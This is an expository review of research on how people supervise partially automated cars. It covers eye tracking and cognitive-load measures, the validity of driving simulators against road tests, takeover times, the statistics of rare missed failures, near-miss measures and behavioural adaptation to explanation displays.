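Gaze direction seems a more reliable guide to supervision than pupil size, because a driver who never looks at a trailer can hardly avoid hitting it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) used three test-track experiments, with 106 drivers in total, to examine whether looking is enough. The drivers supervised a highly reliable but imperfect automated car. After about 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag.

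Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 39 percent) crashed with their eyes on the object.

Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers need to understand that they must act, and that looking at the threat with their hands on the wheel does not guarantee that they understand this. A driver who expects the car to brake can watch an obstacle approach and do nothing. An eye tracker would have classed these drivers as attentive until impact.

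The 28 percent figure is not an estimate of how often this happens on the road, because the count included collisions with a garbage bag, which some drivers may have thought harmless, and people may feel safer on a test track. But even a much lower rate would be a serious objection to using gaze as a measure of readiness.

A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar pattern. When the car drove itself, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had a shorter time to collision than when they drove manually. Only one situation, involving a pedestrian who did not become a hazard, showed a significant difference in how soon drivers first looked, and the researchers suspect that it was a false positive. Automation therefore seems to have delayed drivers' responses to hazards more than it delayed their noticing them.

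Victor's 21 drivers were already looking at the hazard, so an explanation that only drew their eyes to it would have done little for them. They needed to know that the car was not going to stop. These experiments did not test whether a display of the car's planned path would have made this clear.

### What gaze predicts when people get AI advice

Some designers hope to use eye movements to estimate a person's cognitive load and adapt the help that person gets. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such estimates are when an AI system gives advice. Fifty-four people each read 12 claims with supporting evidence and judged them true or false. Four claims came without advice, four with correct AI advice and four with wrong AI advice. After each claim, people rated their load and confidence from 1 to 7.

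| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported load | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Correct judgements | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Even wrong advice made people more confident. With correct advice, they looked at the evidence less and reported less load than without advice. Someone who saw only those two results might conclude that the advice had helped, but accuracy did not differ reliably between conditions.

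The researchers then trained several statistical models to predict each person's answers from eye movements and pupil size, using data from the other participants. Most of the models predicted whether a judgement was right with about 79 percent accuracy. A model that always predicted "right" would have done as well, because people were right about 79 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues still take the result as evidence that eye data carry robust information about correctness.

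A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right judgement than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Models that used only eye-tracking data scored between 0.49 and 0.62, so they barely distinguished right judgements from wrong ones.

The eye-tracking models did slightly better at predicting whether someone would report high or low load, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.69. Models that used only background information, such as age, experience with AI and willingness to trust technology, scored between 0.63 and 0.68. A short questionnaire before the experiment was therefore about as informative as the eye tracker. Combining both kinds of data raised the best score to 0.79, perhaps because background information helps correct for differences in how people use the rating scale.

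The relationship between gaze and load also seemed to depend on the advice. When the researchers trained separate models for each condition, six of the seven had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.68 without advice. With correct advice, all seven scored between 0.52 and 0.60. Each condition had at most 216 trials, so the size of this drop is uncertain. If the same happens in cars, a load detector calibrated on drivers without explanations could be less accurate for drivers who have them. Reading claims at a desk differs greatly from supervising a car, but the experiment gives good reason to check a detector separately in each condition.

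### How reliable the signals are on the road

Lohani and colleagues tested several of these measures on public highways. Seventy-one drivers with no experience of partial automation each drove four cars on separate visits. On each visit they supervised the automation for about 18 minutes in one direction and drove manually for about as long in the other. They also did a detection response task with vibrations as the signal.

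The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between people:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

During partially automated driving, reliability was 0.96 for EEG alpha, 0.80 for heart rate, 0.72 for RMSSD, 0.69 for response time in the detection task and 0.62 for the share of vibrations detected. These values are respectable for recordings in moving cars, and they show that the equipment gives consistent readings outside the laboratory.

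High reliability scores don't show that a signal tracks load. A person's height would score almost 1 because it is the same on every visit. If 96 percent of the variation in alpha comes from lasting differences between people, only 4 percent is left for everything that changed from one drive to the next, including load. To test whether a signal responds to load, researchers have to change the load and check whether the signal changes too. High reliability does help distinguish between people, and it makes a personal baseline more trustworthy.

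An earlier paper from the same project, *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, compared manual with partially automated driving and found no difference. Supervising a car may be as demanding as driving it, at least for people who are new to supervising. The measures may also have missed a difference, or several changes may have cancelled each other out.

Lohani and colleagues found that the signals mostly did not rise and fall together, although they should if they all reflected a single kind of load. Heart rate and RMSSD correlated at −0.66 within people across visits, but both come from the same heartbeats. Between people, heart rate and response time correlated at only −0.04. Measurement noise can't explain such a low figure, because two signals of the same thing with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.69 should still correlate at about √(0.80 × 0.69), or 0.74.

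People with more alpha responded slightly more slowly (a correlation of 0.26), and each person also tended to respond more slowly on visits when their alpha was higher (0.19). Load should have produced the opposite pattern, because it should lower alpha and slow responses. Some drivers may have been drowsy or inattentive rather than overloaded, but the correlations are too small to establish this.

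The researchers conclude that cognitive demand has several dimensions and that different instruments capture different ones. This is plausible, but the correlations would also be low if some signals measured something other than demand, such as fitness or age. The drivers were aged 21 to 64, and older people tend to have lower heart-rate variability and slower responses. Either way, an improvement in one signal out of five is weak evidence that explanations help, unless the researchers named that signal and the direction of change in advance.

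The highway drives also included no staged automation failures, the events that matter most for supervision, because the researchers could not ethically stage them in traffic. A research assistant sat beside the driver to keep the drive safe. The recordings therefore show people monitoring a mostly working car while someone else was watching too.

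## From simulator results to claims about safety

The fifth premise is that explanations that help drivers in the simulator also help them on the motorway. In Wang, He and colleagues' simulator, each of the 48 drivers faced six silent failures in one session, and nobody could get hurt. A driver on a real motorway may go months without a silent failure, then face one after the car has driven perfectly for hours.

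### Direction and size

A simulator has *absolute validity* for an effect if the effect is as large there as on the road. It has *relative validity* if the effect goes in the same direction, even if its size differs. *Beyond Basics* illustrates this with a two-by-two design in which sober and drunk people drive in both settings. The same design works for explanations. In this invented example, the figures are response times in seconds:

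| | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Road | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

This simulator correctly predicts the direction of the display's effect on the road, but not its size. That may be good enough for a designer deciding whether to include the display, but not for a regulator estimating how many crashes it would prevent. Testing whether the effect is the same size in the simulator and on the road means testing an interaction, so it needs as many participants as testing whether the display's benefit depends on load.

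Drug researchers have run such tests. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* reports results for a placebo and two doses of dronabinol, a form of the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. The higher dose increased weaving by similar amounts in both settings, 2.5 centimetres on the road and 3.0 in the simulator. But when drivers followed another car, the lower dose delayed their reactions to its speed changes by 0.95 seconds on the road and only 0.12 in the simulator. Although that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), the published statistics imply only about 11 drivers, so the result is poor evidence that the size of the effect carries over from simulator to road. None of the experiments on explanations described here compared the simulator with the road.

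Driving simulators have a mixed validation record. In *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, Wynne and colleagues found 44 direct comparisons with real driving. Simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them and neither in a third, and more realistic simulators were not consistently more valid. Some simulators were valid for one measure but not for others, as *Portobello* (2024) notes, quoting the review. *Analysis of a Driving Simulator's Steering System*, for example, justifies using its simulator by citing relative validity for variation in headway and lane position. That doesn't tell us whether people in that simulator notice silent failures as they would on the road.

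*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) found only one comparison of drivers' attention in a high-fidelity simulator and on the road. The simulator matched real driving in situations of medium to high demand, but watching an automated car on a quiet motorway demands little, at least until something goes wrong.

### Takeovers in real cars

The main validation evidence for takeovers comes from *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), which compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 others in a Tesla on British motorways. When a voice asked drivers to resume control, the median response took 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road, so the simulator lacked absolute validity. Real danger may have made the motorway drivers quicker, but they also had extra training and easier controls. They could take over with a stalk, the wheel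 or the brake, whereas drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a touchscreen.

Eriksson and colleagues argue that relative validity is strong because takeover times on the road and in the simulator correlated at 0.97. But they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before calculating the correlation. Any two sorted lists rise together, so the sorted ages of one group of drivers would also correlate strongly with the sorted takeover times of another. The correlation shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, including a long tail of slow responses (up to 15 seconds on the road and 26 in the simulator), but not that the simulator would correctly predict the effect of a display.

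In the simulator, drivers took longer to resume control than to hand it over, with published medians of 4.56 and 4.20 seconds. On the road, they were slightly quicker to resume control, with medians of 3.08 and 3.18 seconds. The direction of the difference therefore did not carry over, although the tenth of a second on the road could easily be chance and the different controls may explain the rest.

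The requests were also not urgent. They came every 30 to 45 seconds, and drivers could wait until they felt it was safe. The comparison therefore provides evidence about planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, but little about cases where the car fails to detect a hazard, such as a trailer.

In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) measured takeover times in a real car on a closed track. Fourteen people sat behind the wheel of a Toyota that steered itself along an empty straight at 30 or 50 km/h, with a supervisor in the passenger seat ready to intervene. Before each takeover request, the participants either had no task, did a Stroop task on a phone, searched a bag of chocolate balls for three screws, or typed a text backwards. With no task, they took over after about 0.8 seconds. Typing raised this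 to 1.6 seconds at 30 km/h and 1.35 seconds at 50 km/h.

These times are far shorter than the 2 to 3.5 seconds that the researchers cite from earlier takeover studies. But the request always came 30 seconds after the automation started, there was no hazard to assess, and touching the wheel was enough to take over, so the gap doesn't measure how inaccurate simulators are.

The track results are more useful for checking the effects of different tasks. People searching the bag could keep their eyes on the road most of the time but still took 1.4 seconds to respond. This agrees with the simulator finding that drivers react more slowly when they are holding a tablet, so at least the direction of the effect of busy hands seems to carry over from the simulator to the track.

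During the Stroop task, people also looked up from the phone more often at higher speed, about every three seconds at 50 km/h compared with every four at 30 km/h. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues suggest that the higher speed felt riskier. If so, people may check the road less in a simulator, where there is no risk, than in a real car. They would then miss more hazards that an explanation could point out.

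### What a single session leaves out

Most experiments estimate how explanations affect people who are expecting trouble, often because they have already experienced a takeover or a practice failure. In one simulator study described below, a stopped vehicle appeared about every two and a half minutes, which left participants no time to become complacent. On a real commute, an explanation display might keep a bored driver involved, or the driver might start to ignore it. An hour-long session is too short to show which would happen.

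Training also matters. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google report in which the company's professional test drivers responded to automation failures in 0.84 seconds on average, over 272 events on public roads. They also cite an analysis in which drivers took 2.96 seconds on average to respond to Level 3 takeover requests. The events were not comparable, and the Google report covers occasions when the car left autonomous mode, so it would omit a failure that nobody noticed. Still, an explanation that helps a distracted commuter may describe only what a safety driver has already seen.

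In *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026), participants wore a wristband and answered up to four short surveys a day for a week before a simulator session, apparently the same session that Azimi and colleagues analysed. Lasting differences between people accounted for 82 percent of the variation in heart-rate variability during sleep, 39 percent in reported stress and 15 percent in reported sleep quality. Most of the variation in reported sleep quality was therefore from one night to the next, or noise in the ratings, so drivers may come to a laboratory session after a night that isn't typical for them.

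Hakiminejad and colleagues did not test whether sleep or stress affected takeovers. They followed people over time, but each person used the automation in only one session, so the study can't show how months of using an automated car affect the way people supervise it. To find out, researchers could bring people back to a simulator every week and randomly assign the week of each person's first silent failure. If explanations helped people whose first failure came in week 1 but not those whose first came in week 12, the benefit would have worn off.

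### What a clean record proves

Real supervisors may miss very few failures, and a small experiment can't measure a very low miss rate. Suppose supervisors face n independent failures and catch every one. If their true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

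If 48 drivers each faced six failures and caught all 288, the true miss rate could still be about 1 percent. In a hypothetical fleet of a million cars, each with one failure a year that needs a supervisor, that rate would mean 10,000 missed failures a year.

If responses from the same driver have a correlation of 0.5, the 288 events provide about as much information as 82 independent events, and the bound rises to about 3.6 percent. In the extreme case, where each driver either catches every event or misses every event, the effective sample size is 48, the number of drivers, and the bound is about 6 percent.

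Comparing two low rates is harder still. If supervisors miss 1 failure in 1,000 and explanations halve that rate, an experiment would need about 47,000 failures in each group, more than any simulator study will stage, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

### Near misses

Researchers can learn more from each event by measuring how close it came to a crash, using surrogate safety measures such as the minimum time to collision. These measures give a value for every event, whereas counting only crashes misses the difference between a driver who stopped with half a second to spare and one who stopped with five seconds.

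Researchers have to extrapolate to estimate crash risk from safety margins. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated failures, the time to collision falls below 1 second in 100 cases and below half a second in 10. If the number of cases keeps falling tenfold with each half second, the time to collision reaches zero, a crash, in 1 case. Extreme value theory does this calculation more carefully by fitting a curve to the most dangerous events and extending it to the point of collision. If a display halved the number of close calls, it would presumably halve the crashes too, and researchers could detect the effect with far fewer events than if they counted only crashes.

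Researchers can estimate crashes from close calls only if crashes are more extreme cases of the same behavior, such as braking slightly too late. Some drivers crash because they never look up, and some in Victor and colleagues' experiments watched an obstacle until they hit it. If late braking causes 1 crash per 1,000 failures and these other drivers cause 3 more, a display that helps only the late brakers would halve the close calls but reduce crashes only from 4 to 3.5 per 1,000 failures.

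Although drivers with more near misses also have more crashes, researchers still need evidence that changes which increase safety margins also prevent crashes, and that this would be true of explanations. Until they have it, a longer time to collision shows only that people responded with more time to spare in the staged events.

### When drivers spend the benefit on something else

Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people act in response to a safety measure, and it can use up the measure's benefit. In this invented example, explanations help at both levels of load, but people then feel well informed and take on more secondary tasks:

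| | Miss rate at low load | Miss rate at high load | Time at high load | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 0.10 | 0.30 | 20% | 0.14 |
| With explanations, same habits | 0.08 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.114 |
| With explanations, new habits | 0.08 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.165 |

With the new habits, the overall miss rate is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.165. Supervisors miss more failures than they did without explanations, even though explanations help them at both low and high load. Explanations increase the overall miss rate once supervisors spend more than about 35 percent of their time at high load.

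An experiment that controls when people are under load can't detect this. It would correctly find a benefit in both conditions, and someone who applied its results to people's old habits would predict a miss rate of 0.114. The example assumes that failures are equally common at both levels of load. If drivers save their phone calls for easy roads where the car rarely fails, the harm is smaller.

There is some evidence that informative messages lead people to watch the road less. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) let 30 people choose how to divide their attention between watching the road and searching a touchscreen for a letter Q among Os. The simulated car kept its lane and speed but could not steer around stopped vehicles. People earned a point for each search, lost 15 for coming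 within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle in their lane and lost 25 for a collision or an automatic emergency stop. The highest scorers won cash.

Each person took three drives of about ten minutes, in a balanced order. On one drive the car gave no messages. On another it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead", and on the third it added either "No action needed" or "Take control now". With either kind of message, people trusted the car more and spent about 12 percent of the time looking at the road, compared with 18 percent without messages. With the fullest messages, they also rated their situation awareness higher, so people felt more aware while looking at the road a third less. (The published overall awareness scores don't follow from their published components by the formula in the paper, so their exact values are uncertain.)

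Petersen and colleagues considered this a success because they wanted to free drivers to do other things. Drivers were also responding sensibly to the payoffs and to a car that announced every stopped vehicle. But "Take control now" is a takeover request, and a driver who has learned to wait for it would be less likely to be watching the road when the car fails without warning.

According to the abstract, the messages improved performance on the search task, but the average score hardly changed. The estimated effect was 0.3 searches, on an average of about 145, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.4 to 3.0. The researchers did find an interaction in which people who trusted the car more completed more searches, mainly when they had the fullest messages. Since people rated their trust after each drive, a good score may have raised their trust, rather than trust raising their score.

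In the same experiment, people changed lanes 130 metres from the stopped vehicle with the short message and 85 metres from it with the fullest one, or about 4.2 and 2.7 seconds away at 70 miles per hour. Without any message the distance was 97 metres, which did not differ reliably from 85. Petersen and colleagues treat the shorter distance with the fullest message as a sign of trust, while a safety researcher would treat it as a smaller safety margin, and both could be right.

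Field data show how people behave when no experimenter has given them a task. In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) analysed 10,139 episodes of touchscreen use recorded over three months in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars. Compared with manual driving, the average glance at the screen was 12 percent longer with adaptive cruise control and 20 percent longer when the car also steered. The odds that an episode included a glance of more than two seconds were 2.7 and 3.6 times as high, respectively. Their model implies that about 28 percent of episodes included such a glance in manual driving, compared with 59 percent when the car also steered.

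Drivers adjusted to the road by looking at the screen for less time at higher speeds and using the map less on bends, but automation had a larger effect than speed or bends. This pattern is consistent with adaptation.

The comparison is observational, so automation may not have caused the whole difference. Drivers may switch it on when traffic is light, and the model accounted for speed and bends but not traffic. Privacy rules prevented Ebel and colleagues from identifying individuals, so they couldn't rule out that drivers who use automation take longer looks at screens even without it. All the drivers were employees with special licences. The data also contain only episodes in which someone touched the screen, so they can't show whether automation made drivers use the screen more often, although the paper says that it did. The study shows that drivers may relax when a car seems capable,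 but it didn't test whether explanations make them relax further.

Experimenters can test for adaptation by letting people choose when to do the secondary task and measuring the time they spend on it as an outcome. They could then estimate the overall miss rate in the last column of the table, which is the rate that matters on the road.

### A ladder of evidence

The settings in which researchers test supervision form a rough ladder, and each rung supports a different claim.

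| Setting | What it adds | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Video survey | Many people, identical scenes | People understand the explanation and find it believable |
| Simulator | Real-time control, dangerous failures | The explanation changes how people respond to staged failures |
| Test track | A real car and some real risk | The response is similar in a moving car |
| Public road with a safety driver | Traffic and real consequences | People notice and use the explanation in ordinary driving |
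| Records from customers' cars | Months of habit, tasks people choose | Drivers with the explanation behave differently, for whatever reason |
| Randomised field deployment | All of this plus random assignment | The explanation reduces near misses or, with enough cars, crashes |

A higher rung is more realistic but doesn't always provide better evidence about causes. A randomised simulator experiment is better evidence of a display's effects than fleet records in which drivers chose whether to switch it on. Results from different rungs can also conflict. Brown, Marshall and colleagues note in *Replicating Test Track Protocols in a Simulator* that different methods of evaluating safety systems often disagree, and they designed a simulator study to see how closely it could reproduce test-track results.

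Some methods combine simulator and road testing. Portobello uses mixed reality to move simulator studies onto real roads, adding computer-generated events to a real drive. The driver feels real motion and sees a real street, but the hazard exists only in software. Researchers might be able to use this method to run the two-by-two comparison of simulator and road with the same hazards and explanations.

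Researchers still need simulators because they cannot ethically make a car miss a trailer on a public motorway to see whether the driver brakes. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* likewise notes that researchers could never perform its critical scenarios safely in the real world. Waiting for natural failures avoids the ethical problem, but each failure is different, and most drivers who experience one will not be on the phone at that moment. In a simulator, every driver can face the same failure at the same point in the same memory task. Researchers need this consistency to estimate the effect of explanations under load.

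Simulator results that depend on physical limits probably also carry over to real cars better than results that depend on boredom, fear or trust, which a short session without danger reproduces badly. For example, a 14-second message lasts as long in a real car as in a simulator, and a driver whose hands are full has to free them in both. This reasoning is based on how the effects arise, and validation studies have not yet tested it for explanations.

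For the top rung, a carmaker could use a software update to switch on explanations in a random half of its cars. If each car had three failures a year that needed a supervisor, collecting the 47,000 failures per group calculated above would take about 16,000 cars in each group for a year. A large manufacturer could do this, but a university could not. Counting near misses would give an answer sooner, and the comparison would include any change in how often drivers picked up their phones.

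The hardest part would be counting the failures that supervisors missed without consequences, such as a car that drifted towards a barrier and corrected itself. The company would have to reconstruct these from recordings, using the same rules for both groups and without knowing which cars had the display. Before testing the display on public roads, it would also need to check in a simulator whether the display makes drivers miss things, and decide how large a rise in near misses would end the trial.
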